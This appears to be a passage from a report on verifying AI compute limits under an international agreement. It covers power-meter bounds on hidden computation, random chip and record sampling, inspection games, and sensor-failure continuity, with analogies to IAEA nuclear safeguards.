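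Distributed training creates the opposite difficulty, because a host may be able to combine unexplained computation from several sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an agreement might have to cover data centres with as few as about 5,000 chips. With chips as fast as those in the example cluster, an uncertainty of 10 percentage points in utilisation leaves about 3.9×10^24 operations a quarter unexplained at one such site. This is well below the EU threshold, but three sites together exceed it. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained computation across all of a host's clusters, including those that did not look suspicious on their own.

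## How much undeclared computation a power meter can rule out

An electricity meter seems to avoid the problem of unknown utilisation in the compute balance. Every operation uses some energy, so a verifier can calculate the most operations a cluster could have done by dividing the energy the cluster used by the least energy an operation can take.

Nuclear inspectors already reason like this about research reactors, which produce plutonium as a by-product. *Safeguards at research reactors* (Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm, 1996) states that a reactor with a heat output below about 25 megawatts cannot make a significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg) in a year. That is slightly under a gram per megawatt per day. Reactors above this level get extra checks. The IAEA's *Verifying the Research* (2019) describes a monitor that measures the flow of coolant and the heat it removes, from which inspectors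 calculate how much plutonium the reactor is producing. How much a reactor can actually produce depends on its design and operation, but its heat output gives a useful upper limit.

For chips, the corresponding figure is the energy per operation. Baker and colleagues had called the conversion from power to operations uncertain. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured that uncertainty on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, and calculated how much undeclared computation it could hide.

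### Why one reading fits different amounts of work

Kimpson and colleagues model the power a chip draws as

P = rF + P₀

Here P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy each operation adds. P₀ is the overhead, the power the chip draws even when it computes nothing, for instance through leakage current. If the verifier knew r and P₀ exactly, it could subtract P₀ from the meter reading and divide by r to get F.

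But r varies. For calculations on 16-bit numbers, Kimpson and colleagues measured values between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. If a chip draws 300 W, of which 80 W is overhead, the other 220 W could power 2×10^14 operations a second at the low end of the range, but only half as many at the high end.

The energy goes into charging and discharging tiny circuits, and it depends on four properties of the work:

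- **Number format.** Longer numbers need more circuitry. Between the cheapest format tested (8-bit integers) and the most expensive (32-bit numbers), the energy per operation differed by a factor of 13.5.
- **Values.** A circuit uses more energy when its inputs change, so multiplying varied numbers costs more than multiplying the same number repeatedly. This made a difference of 1.88 times.
- **Memory.** Data from distant memory takes more energy to fetch. The difference was only 4% in these tests because they used large matrix multiplications, which do a lot of arithmetic on each number fetched. Jobs that lean more heavily on memory would probably show a larger effect.
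- **Voltage.** A faster clock does not in itself change the energy per operation, since a chip running twice as fast draws the extra power for half as long. But higher speeds need higher voltages, and the energy rises with the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock on their machine, so they estimated a factor of about 1.5 from the usual voltage range.

Power draw can be a misleading measure of computation because it also depends on the input values. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 with two sets of inputs. The chip drew about 239 W when every entry in a matrix was the same number and about 398 W when the entries were random. It was also 4% slower with the random numbers, so it drew more power while doing less work per second.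 In a 2024 study cited by *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), Gregersen and colleagues changed an A100's power draw by nearly 40% through the input values and repeated some of the tests on an H100 and two other chips.

### The energy limit and the capacity limit

Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading cannot exclude, expressed as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.5, the host could have hidden half of that full-speed computation without the total energy looking wrong.

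These limits on undeclared computation assume that the host cannot tamper with the meter or bypass it, and that the declared work really ran in its declared format. If the host invented a training run, it could use that run's energy for another job and the meter reading would still match the declaration. The declaration must also count every operation the chips executed, including any recomputation.

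The verifier can only raise an alarm if the cluster used more energy than an honest host might have needed. The highest honest total comes from declared work at its most expensive plus the highest plausible overhead. If the real work and overhead were both at their cheapest, there is a gap between what the host used for them and what it could have used without suspicion. Hidden work has to fit inside that gap, which gives the energy limit:

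β ≤ [h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP₀ ÷ F_max] ÷ r_hidden

It also has to fit on whatever part of the machine the declared work leaves free, which gives the capacity limit:

β ≤ (1 − h) × γ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| h | Declared work as a share of what the machine could do at full speed | The host's choice |
| r_high, r_low | Most and least energy that a declared operation might take | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
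| r_hidden | Least energy that a hidden operation adds | 0.51 picojoules |
| ΔP₀ | Width of the range of plausible overhead | 41.2 W |
| F_max | Full speed in the declared format (16-bit) | 3.12×10^14 operations a second |
| γ | Speed of the hidden format (8-bit) relative to the declared one | 2 |

The lower of the two limits applies. They move in opposite directions as h changes, because more declared work widens the energy gap but leaves less of the machine free. The host chooses h, so a verifier can rely only on the highest value of β over all possible declarations, which occurs where the two limits meet.

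On the A100, the two limits meet when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity. The chip then performs 1.31×10^14 declared operations a second, and an uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules per operation amounts to 143 W. Overhead uncertainty adds 41 W, for a total of 184 W. Hidden 8-bit operations use 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 W could power 3.6×10^14 of them a second, or 1.16 times the chip's full speed in the declared format. The capacity limit gives the same answer, since 58% of the machine is free and 8-bit operations run twice as fast as operations in the declared format. That speed difference is also why β can exceed one.

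The worst case is close to ordinary practice. The example cluster's host declares that its training run used 40% of the chips' top speed.

### What Kimpson and colleagues measured

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used by declared work by multiplying matrices in 60 combinations of number format, input values and memory use, and reading the chip's built-in energy counter. To estimate the overhead, they took 25 power readings with the chip in various idle states. These ranged from 62.9 W for a cold chip to 96.2 W for one that had just finished a heavy job. They widened the range by 5% at each end to allow for errors in the counter.

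A different experiment measured the energy used by hidden work. In a series of ten-second windows, the chip performed a fixed amount of declared work and then a varying amount of extra work. The relevant measure is the increase in energy for each extra operation. Dividing total energy by total operations would overstate the energy used by hidden work, because the total includes overhead that the chip would have drawn anyway.

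The resulting worst case of 1.16 is pessimistic. It assumes that declared work, overhead and hidden work can all be at their lowest energy use in the same window, which may be physically impossible. It also uses the manufacturer's published speeds, whereas the speeds the team reached in its own tests would give 0.91. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers like the declared work, the figure is 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues think this restriction is reasonable if the concern is the secret training of a frontier model, since they don't consider 8-bit integer training a viable way to produce one.

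They also tested whether a real schedule could exploit the ambiguity. On another A100, they compared honest runs with runs that performed the same declared operations on inputs that took less energy and added hidden work. The alarm threshold was three standard deviations above the average energy of the honest runs. The largest hidden load that stayed below it was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, with declared work at 21.6%. Under the formula, up to 0.72 could be hidden at that level. The worst case for a meter combined with a format check therefore lies between 0.41, which is already a large hidden load, and 1.16.

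With a β of 1.16, the power reading for the example cluster could not rule out about 1.8×10^26 undeclared operations in a quarter. With a β of 0.41, it could not rule out 6.4×10^25, more than six times the EU threshold. These figures are only illustrative because the measurements come from a different chip.

### How declarations and re-runs narrow the range

Even the 1.16 depends on more than a meter, because the verifier has to know the format of the declared work. If it doesn't, the cost of a declared operation could be anywhere from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules. Kimpson and colleagues then add further information and restrictions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place:

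| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Example cluster (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the format of the declared work | 1.16 | 1.8×10^26 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 5.3×10^25 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the AI workloads measured | 0.071 | 1.1×10^25 |
| Overhead is that of a chip in use | 0.059 | 9×10^24 |

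By re-running the declared work, the verifier can measure how much energy it uses on the host's actual data. The range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules then shrinks to one value, plus an error for differences between the verifier's chips and the host's. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%. They assume an error of 0.05 picojoules, but they have not tested other types of chip. An error of 0.2 picojoules, which they use to represent chips from different manufacturers, would raise β from 0.34 to about 0.54.

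A larger problem is that the verifier may not know the clock speed at which the host ran its chips. Without it, the verifier doesn't know the voltage either, and the energy use it measures may be wrong by a factor of about 1.5. β then remains at roughly one, and the re-run has achieved almost nothing. The chips could report their clock speed in a signed statement, the facility could fix the speed by policy, or an antenna near the rack might detect it from the chips' electromagnetic emissions. Kimpson and colleagues say none of these methods is ready for use.

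The next reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the hidden work resembles running a trained language model. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiments were multiplications of zeros, which accomplish nothing. For a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues converted one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a trained language model, to 8-bit numbers and ran it on data from real text. In the two configurations they tried, each operation added at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much as before, so a given amount of spare energy could power only about a fifth as many operations. But a verifier cannot see hidden work, so it cannot confirm that the work is of this kind, and Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful computation uses this much energy.

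The team made the last, smaller reduction by excluding the lowest idle readings, because a chip that has been working throughout the period cannot have the overhead of a cold, unused one. This cut the uncertainty in the overhead from 41.2 W to 31.3 W. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining ambiguity, and a separate trusted measurement of it would lower β further, to 0.030.

β falls by a factor of about 20 from top to bottom. Re-running the work at a known clock speed accounts for a factor of 3.4, and the remaining factor of 5.8 comes from the assumptions about hidden work and overhead. Of these, a host can offer only the re-run as evidence. The re-run also shows that a meter is more informative when the host declares more, because each confirmed detail removes an innocent explanation for extra energy use.

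In the example, the lowest value of β, 0.059, limits hidden computation to just under the EU threshold. Because β is a share of capacity, this limit grows with the size of the cluster and the length of the period. Over two quarters it would be about 1.8×10^25 operations, so a secret run spread over six months could exceed the threshold.

### Where a meter is most useful

Power readings can give a much better estimate when the host isn't trying to mislead anyone. In *FLOP Around and Find Out*, a project supported by the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, a researcher trained small language models on two Nvidia V100 chips in 88 configurations and estimated the number of operations from readings the chips reported. Estimates from power alone had a median error of 12.9% on configurations the estimator had not seen. The best version, a small neural network that also used memory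 and network readings, reduced this to 10.4%.

Those errors are small because the estimator relied on typical energy use, learned from similar jobs that all used 16-bit numbers. When the researcher acted as an uncooperative host, the median error rose to about 25% under the strongest strategy, and in the worst configuration the estimator underestimated the computation by 41%. An error that large would make a run of 1.6×10^25 operations look like one of 9.4×10^24, just under the EU threshold. Typical energy use is useful for spotting honest mistakes in a declaration, but a limit on how much computation a determined cheat could hide has to be based on the extremes of energy use.

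In all these tests, Kimpson and colleagues used the chip's own counter and trusted it as laboratory equipment. A verifier's instrument would be less convenient. An outside meter on the power supply would also register cooling and power-conversion losses, making the overhead less certain and β higher. They also have not extended the formula to a whole facility, where the host decides how to divide the declared work among thousands of chips.

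They also considered only total energy. The way power rises and falls over time may help show what kind of work is running. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests this separately.

A power meter is most useful for ruling out hidden work when a chip is supposed to be idle. With h at zero, there is no declared work whose energy use could be in doubt, so the only uncertainty is in the overhead. On the A100 figures, hidden work could then use at most 26% of capacity, or 5% if each hidden operation takes as much energy as those in the Pythia tests. Over the 15 days when the example cluster was under repair, these limits allow about 6.7×10^24 or 1.4×10^24 operations, both below the EU threshold. Over the 75 working days, with only the number format confirmed, the same formula allows about 1.3×10^26 hidden operations. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm describe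 a similar use of power monitoring at large research reactors, where it can help confirm that a reactor is shut down or has not run long enough to make a significant quantity of plutonium.

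## Checking a sample when full coverage is impossible

Even a power meter running on every chip all quarter may not rule out a forbidden training run. An inspector who removes a server, reads its logs and looks for tampering could learn much more, but nobody can do that for 20,000 chips every quarter. The verifier therefore has to examine a few chips and draw conclusions about the rest.

Coverage can be incomplete in four ways. The inspector may examine only some of the items, such as 35 chips out of 20,000, or be present only some of the time, such as 12 days out of 90. The test may detect only some types of activity, such as training but not inference. And the verifier may know about only some of the host's sites.

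Random sampling works when a verifier can't check every chip or every period, because the chips' serial numbers or the calendar provide a complete list to draw from. An undeclared data centre isn't on any list, so it can't be selected however large the sample is. A larger sample also doesn't help if the inspector can't recognise an activity, since they would miss it on every chip. A "90% chance of detection" therefore applies only to listed chips and to activities the inspector can recognise.

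### The chance of missing every false item

Suppose N chips are on the list, d of them did undeclared work, and the inspector picks n at random. The first pick misses with probability (N − d)/N. If it does, N − 1 chips remain, of which N − d − 1 are honest, and so on. The chance of missing every false chip is

Q = (N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

A simpler version starts from the false chips. Each one escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If the escapes are treated as independent, which is nearly true here, all d escape with probability (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to 1 − P, where P is the detection probability the verifier wants, gives

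n ≈ N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/d))

The IAEA uses an approximation of this kind. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, the approximation gives a sample at most three items larger than the exact formula does in any case that matters for safeguards.

To find d, the verifier asks how many items the host would need for a violation. In 90 days at full speed, one chip in the example cluster performs about 7.8×10^21 operations, so a run of 10^25 needs at least 1,286 chips, or 6.4% of the cluster. The table gives the sample sizes for this case and two smaller ones, at the detection levels that the IAEA calls low, medium and high:

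| Chips doing undeclared work | Most they could do in 90 days | Sample for 20% | Sample for 50% | Sample for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,286 (6.4%) | 10^25 operations | 4 | 11 | 35 |
| 200 (1%) | 1.6×10^24 | 23 | 70 | 230 |
| 2 | 1.6×10^22 | 2,100 | 5,900 | 13,700 |

A sample of 35 is cautious because it assumes that the host runs its chips at 100% utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the run would need about 3,200 chips, and a sample of 14 would be enough.

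Nuclear inspectors often have a harder task. If a store holds 500 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, four cans make up a significant quantity, and inspectors must sample 219 cans to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four. A large training run is easier to find by sampling because it uses so many chips. This advantage shrinks as the host's stock grows. If the host has 200,000 chips, 1,286 are only 0.64% of the total, and the required sample rises to about 360.

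The formula also assumes that all the items are alike. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when they differ. A state that takes material from as few items as possible would choose the fullest ones, and a host would likewise choose its fastest chips. If 2,000 of the 20,000 chips were three times as fast as the rest, about 430 of them could complete the run, and a sample from the whole cluster would need 107 chips instead of 35. The verifier could avoid most of this increase by sampling the fast chips separately, since ten of them would be enough to catch a run that used only fast chips.

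### When an examination can miss

The discussion so far has assumed that examining a false chip always exposes it. The IAEA's detection probability combines the chance of selecting a defective item with the chance that the measurement then identifies the defect.

If an examination identifies a false chip only half the time, the 35-chip sample has a 68% chance of detecting the run instead of 90%. Examining 71 chips brings the chance back to 90%. If an examination succeeds only one time in ten, the 35-chip sample has a 20% chance, and the verifier needs to examine about 360 chips to reach 90%. For very small violations, even examining every chip may not be enough to reach 90%. With two false chips among 20,000 and an examination that works half the time, checking all of them would give only a 75% chance of detection.

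These figures assume that each examination succeeds or fails independently. If the host has found a way to forge logs that defeats the inspector's test, it will use that method on every false chip, and all the tests will fail. If the verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that such a method exists, its chance of detection is at most 50%, even if it examines every chip. As with the badly calibrated scale in a material balance, repeating the test doesn't help, so the verifier needs a different kind of test.

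The IAEA's nested sampling plans divide the sample among two or three methods of different precision, which keeps the number of the most precise measurements low. Compute inspectors could, for example, read the serial numbers and logs of many chips and take only a few to a laboratory to check for physical tampering.

### Random dates and short notice

A host can also concentrate a violation in time. Instead of using 6.4% of the chips for 90 days, it could use all of them for 5.8 days. An inspector who visits once and checks what 35 chips are running has a 90% chance of catching the smaller, longer operation, but only a 6.4% chance of arriving during the short one. If the inspector made each of the 35 checks at a separate random time, the chance would be 90% in both cases. The verifier therefore has to sample across both chips and time, unless the chips keep a record of their past work.

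The same formula works for days. Suppose the host secretly trained a model during the 15 days of cooling repairs. Inspectors who visited on 12 days drawn at random from the 90 would have a 90% chance of being there on at least one of those 15 days. For events, the IAEA calculates the chance of selection from how often inspectors look and how long the traces persist. Fewer visits are needed when traces last longer, so if a log preserved traces of the run for another 30 days, four visits would be enough for a 90% chance of detecting it.

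All this assumes the visit is a surprise. A host that hears about it the evening before can stop the secret job, load the declared one and lose only a few hours of work. The IAEA distinguishes between random inspections, held on a date chosen by chance, short-notice inspections, which give the state less warning than usual, and unannounced inspections, which give no warning before the inspectors arrive. A random inspection with a week's notice would be almost useless against a job the host can stop in minutes.

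At fuel fabrication plants, the operator sends its operating data to an electronic "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates to check it. The operator submits the data before it knows which entries they will check, so it can't report honestly only on those days. A cluster's operator could file a daily list of jobs and the chips they ran on in the same way.

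Inspectors sometimes visit two or more plants at once to catch material borrowed between them. A host with two data centres could move a hidden job more quickly, over the network, to whichever site has no inspectors. Simultaneous visits would counter this too, at least among the sites the verifier knows about.

Sensitive technology limits what inspectors can do on surprise visits. At some uranium enrichment plants, they can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but only for agreed activities such as visual checks, radiation measurements and sampling, which protects the details of the enrichment process. A data centre operator would probably demand similar limits before letting anyone near its servers.

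### An inspection game with two months and one visit

Random inspection works best when the verifier takes the host's reactions into account. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping to an obligation it may want to violate. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents the approach as an extension of a statistical test, in which the inspector has to deal with both chance and an opponent who chooses when and how to cheat.

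*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods or events, such as earth tremors under a nuclear test ban. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) generalises this game and solves a small case that fits a compute cluster well.

Suppose the verifier has one visit to use in two months, and the host can run one secret job in either month. The host sees whether the verifier has come, but the verifier discovers the job only by visiting in the month when it runs. A successful violation is worth 1 to the host and −1 to the verifier. If the verifier catches the host, the signs are reversed, and if the host complies in both months, both get 0. Here are the verifier's payoffs from its choice in the first month:

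| | Host complies in month 1 | Host cheats in month 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier visits in month 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Verifier waits | 0 | −1 |

The top-left entry is −1 because a verifier that has used its only visit can't stop the host from cheating in the second month. If the verifier waits and the host complies, the visit is still available in the second month, so the host has no reason to cheat.

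Both sides need to be unpredictable. The host would exploit a fixed schedule by cheating in the first month if the verifier always waited, or in the second if the verifier always came in the first. The verifier should therefore visit in the first month with probability 1/3. The host's expected payoff is then 1/3 whether it cheats immediately (2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1) or complies for now (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0). The host cheats in the first month with probability 1/3. It gets away with a violation four times in nine, is caught once in nine, and complies in both months the other four.

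A heavier penalty helps less than one might expect. If the penalty for being caught is b instead of 1, the verifier's best probability of visiting early is 1/(2 + b), which is also the host's expected gain. When b is 10, both are 1/12. The gain never falls to zero, because there is always some chance that the host will see the verifier use up its only visit.

In practice, catching a violation is also bad for the verifier, because it means the agreement failed to prevent one. Von Stengel therefore also analyses a version in which both sides lose when a violation is caught. Suppose the verifier then loses 0.5 and the host loses 1. If the two sides choose simultaneously, the verifier expects to lose 2/3. If the verifier instead publicly commits to its random schedule, using something like a roulette wheel whose odds the host can check, it loses only 1/3. It visits with the same probability as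 before, but the host now complies for as long as a visit remains, whereas without the commitment the host would cheat in the first month with probability 2/3.

Even with commitment, the host can cheat freely once the visits run out. Von Stengel suggests, as an extension, that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number. If every month carries the same independent chance of a visit, no month is safe for cheating. The host no longer gains from cheating, on average, once that chance reaches 1/(1 + b), where b is the loss from a caught violation divided by the gain from a successful one. This threshold is 50% if the loss equals the gain, and 10% if the loss is nine times as large. The drawback is that the inspection budget becomes unpredictable.

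With several hosts, the verifier also has to divide its effort. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* considers two inspected parties and finds that the verifier should spread its effort if each additional unit raises the chance of detection by less than the one before, and concentrate on one party chosen at random if each raises it by more. Chip sampling has diminishing returns. Sampling 35 chips at each of two clusters like the example gives a 90% chance of detection at each, whereas sampling 70 at one gives a 99% chance there and none at the other. Concentrating would make sense if an inspection team had to spend a week on site before it could find anything.

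### What a cheat stands to lose

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, uses a related argument from *Security Against Covert Adversaries* by Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary wants to cheat but also wants to look honest. Cheating is deterred if

chance of detection × cost of exposure > expected gain

The loss from exposure has to be about 1.1 times the expected gain if the chance of detection is 90%, and five times the gain if the chance is 20%. The condition counts the expected gain in full because the host keeps the model even if it is caught after the training run has finished. This makes the condition stricter than in the inspection game, where a host that gets caught gains nothing.

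Cankaya concludes from this argument that a verification system doesn't have to make every forbidden job physically impossible. A covert attacker has to avoid detection every time, unlike one who doesn't mind exposure and can keep trying. If a host cheats every quarter, with an independent 20% chance of detection each quarter, the verifier has an 83% chance of catching it within two years.

That reasoning is much weaker if a host needs only one secret run to get the model it wants, because it then faces the 20% risk only once. The gain, such as a lasting military advantage, may also be so large that no penalty the other side could credibly threaten would outweigh it. The reasoning also doesn't apply to a host that is ready to leave the agreement openly, since such a host isn't a covert adversary.

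Deterrence is also weaker if the host can explain away the evidence. Cankaya notes that a failed check doesn't show whether the host cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case. Suppose the verifier detects 90% of violations, but only one detection in ten convinces other states that the host cheated. The chance that a violation is exposed is then 9%, so the host's loss from exposure has to be about 11 times its gain from cheating. The verifier can't solve this by treating every mismatch as cheating, because false accusations would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical false alarms beforehand and to agree on how an investigation would proceed.

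Another weakness, which Cankaya acknowledges, is that a state could build a copy of the monitoring system, test attacks in secret and use only those that work reliably. The state would then know that its real chance of exposure was much lower than the verifier believed. Cankaya proposes several layers of checks, all of which an attack would have to defeat at once. This helps to the extent that the layers don't share a flaw.

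### Shavit's plan for sampling chips

Shavit (2023) gave the first detailed account of sampling in compute verification, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit explicitly assumes a covert adversary and proposes a way to inspect a chip after its job has finished.

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of the weights. At random moments, built-in software would briefly freeze the chip, copy this piece to the host's storage and calculate a short fingerprint of it. The chip would keep the fingerprint in memory that only this software can write to, or send it to a server the verifier trusts. The moments must be random because a host that knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand.

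The verifier then picks chips at random and has them inspected on site or at a neutral location. The inspector confirms the serial number, reads the fingerprints and looks for tampering. Confirming the serial number also shows that the host hasn't secretly sold the chip. Shavit wants physical inspection because experts generally accept that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its digital protections, though most such attacks leave damage that is hard to hide. For each fingerprint, the host must provide a record of the training run that produced it, and the verifier tests that record separately.

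Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m ÷ T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| P | Detection probability wanted | 0.9 |
| H | Operations in the run | 10^25 |
| a | Operations a chip can do per day | 8.64×10^19 |
| T | Length of the run | 90 days |
| C | Chips the host owns | 20,000 |
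| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| T_m | Monitoring period | 30 days |

H ÷ aT is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, which is 1,286 in the example. Dividing this by C gives the earlier 6.4%. The term with e is the chance that a chip took at least one snapshot during the period, about 95%, and serves as the identification probability. The last factor spreads the work over the three months of the run. The result is 13 chips a month.

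A snapshot from early in a run looks the same whether the host later stopped at the limit of H operations or went past it. Only snapshots taken after the first H operations prove a violation, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. To catch a run of 10^25 operations with the stated probability, the verifier has to set H at 5 × 10^24, which raises the sample to 25 chips a month.

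Shavit also checks whether the host could avoid detection by changing how many chips it uses and for how long. If it uses fewer chips for longer, each monthly sample is less likely to include one of them, but the run spans more samples. Even stretching the run a hundredfold lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely, because the same total number of snapshots is spread over more chips.

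For whole stocks of H100 chips, Shavit estimates how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end:

| Size of run in operations | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14×10^23 (GPT-3, from 2020) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9×10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27×10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

The number of inspections needed is proportional to the stock of chips and inversely proportional to the size of the run. A host could exploit this by spreading a run over several companies, each contributing a small share of its chips. Shavit proposes treating all the chips in the world as a single stock, at least when looking for the largest runs. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, finding a run of about 10^25 operations would take some 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require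 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

The estimate of 1,000 chips a year is an assumption. It means inspecting about four chips every working day, including the search for tampering. The estimate also assumes that the threshold stays fixed. Lowering the threshold to keep up with better algorithms would increase the number of inspections, as would having more chips or faster ones.

Much of the plan depended on technology that didn't exist in 2023. The chip's software has to find the weights in memory, but different programs store them in different places. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate. Until someone finds one, some chips have to be exempt from the snapshots, and the guarantee covers only the chips the host lets the verifier monitor. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use,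 many without the necessary security features. The verifier would also need a trustworthy directory of who owns every chip, or the sample would come from an incomplete list.

### From sampling chips to sampling records

Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed many of these parts as research problems. Some of the security features that Shavit's plan needs, such as a check that a chip starts only with approved software, had become common because they also protect against hackers. But versions that a rival state would trust still needed openly published and thoroughly vetted designs, protection against physical tampering, and adoption by the leading chip makers. States might have to replace chips that lack these versions.

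Cankaya's draft proposes a method that would not require new chips. Devices on the network cables would record all the traffic between machines, and the verifier would receive only fingerprints of the records. It would later choose some records at random, and the host would have to submit the originals to a secure facility that checks them and releases only an agreed result. The verifier would thus sample records of work instead of chips, and the host would have to commit to the records before knowing which ones the verifier will choose, much as with the mailbox at a fuel plant. Inspectors would still sample the physical equipment to check the wiring and any seals.

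A small sample of records is usually enough to find a large violation. If 1% of a day's records come from undeclared work, a sample of about 230 has a 90% chance of including at least one of them, whether there are a million records or a billion. But Cankaya also wants to detect the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which may take only a few requests. If 100 requests out of 10 million were forbidden, the verifier would have to draw about 228,000 records for a 90% chance of including at least one. Software would have to do nearly all the checking, and Cankaya expects it to screen millions of jobs a day.

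Cankaya has put this draft design forward for criticism before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. The verifier doesn't have to trust the host's chips to log their own work, but the recording devices must capture all traffic. Traffic over an unmonitored cable leaves no record, so it can't appear in the verifier's sample, however large the sample is.

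## What a monitoring system can still claim after sensors fail

Instruments break, lose power and run out of memory. A verifier then has to decide what it can still conclude about the hours without readings.

Nuclear inspectors try to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nothing changed between two measurements. They do this through containment and surveillance. Containment is a physical barrier, such as a wall or a sealed container, that nobody can get past without leaving evidence. Surveillance is observation, by people or instruments, that would reveal anyone moving nuclear material or tampering with the barrier.

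### How a seal saves a measurement

Suppose an inspector measures the spent fuel in a steel cask and fastens a numbered seal to the lid. A year later, the inspector checks the seal's number and looks for damage. If the seal is intact, last year's measurement still holds and the visit takes minutes. If it is broken, the inspector has to measure the fuel again, which may mean opening the heavily shielded cask.

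The IAEA normally uses two containment or surveillance measures on the same material where measuring it again would be difficult. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists a newly approved system of this kind at a dry storage facility in Brazil. Inspectors can also run a seal between a cask and an immovable object so they don't have to lift the cask to examine its underside.

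Seals don't work for material that has to move, so at reactors that refuel while running, the agency uses unattended monitors, which take measurements continuously without an inspector present. One detector near the core registers fuel bundles as they leave, and another counts them on their way into the storage pond. If one fails, the other's count is still available.

In a data centre, seals would work well for chips in storage and for the wiring between machines. They could also help verify some idle time. In the example, an inspector could seal the circuit breakers in the "off" position when the cooling repairs begin and check them 15 days later. If the seals are intact and the chips have no other power supply, the verifier needs no readings from those 15 days. The chips are supposed to be running for the other 75 days, and a seal can't show what they are computing.

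### Keeping a record through a breakdown

A second instrument helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. A camera needs light and power, whereas a simple metal seal needs neither. But a broken seal doesn't show when someone opened the container or what they took, which a camera might record.

Suppose a meter on the example cluster is down 1% of the time, or 21.6 hours a quarter. A second meter with the same failure rate would reduce the time without any reading to about 13 minutes a quarter, provided the two fail independently. If they share a power supply that is down 0.5% of the time, both will be out for at least 10.8 hours. A third meter on the same supply would barely change this.

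A power cut is dangerous only if the instruments lose power while the chips keep running. To prevent this, the instruments need their own batteries or a supply that the host can't cut without also shutting down the cluster.

Communication can fail too. Some IAEA systems send data to the agency's offices and also record it internally as a backup. If the connection drops for six hours, the verifier gets the readings late but loses nothing. The instruments also send state-of-health data, reports about their own operation that can reveal a fault or tampering. Regular reports let the agency repair a fault early enough to meet its timeliness goals. The example cluster could finish a forbidden run within days, so discovering a dead meter at the end of the quarter would be far too late.

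A household electricity meter keeps a running total, so a missed reading loses only the detail of when the power was used. If a data centre's meters also keep a total that survives a restart, the verifier can subtract the last total before a gap from the first total after it to find how much energy the chips used in between.

A verifier can sometimes fill a gap in its data from another source. Krawec argues that the nuclear system works because the agency compares states' reports with its own inspection data and with outside information. If the meter on one row of chips fails, the verifier could subtract the readings of the other rows from the building's total, but this gives only a rough answer. If the cluster draws 20 megawatts, divided equally among 40 rows, a 1% error in the building's meter is 200 kilowatts, or 40% of what one row uses.

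Some evidence disappears unless the host has to keep it until the verifier has checked for gaps. The IAEA describes a system that compares an operator's declarations with instrument data almost immediately and confirms that they match before the operator takes an irreversible step, such as welding a canister of spent fuel shut. A compute agreement could require the same check before the host deletes intermediate copies of a model. If the meters had failed during part of the training run, the host would still have the copies from those hours.

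### How inspectors lost track of Iran's programme

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers gave the International Atomic Energy Agency extra monitoring rights, including in the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran stopped complying in stages from May 2019. In February 2021, Iran ended the extra monitoring. Some of the agency's cameras stayed in place, but Iran kept the recordings.

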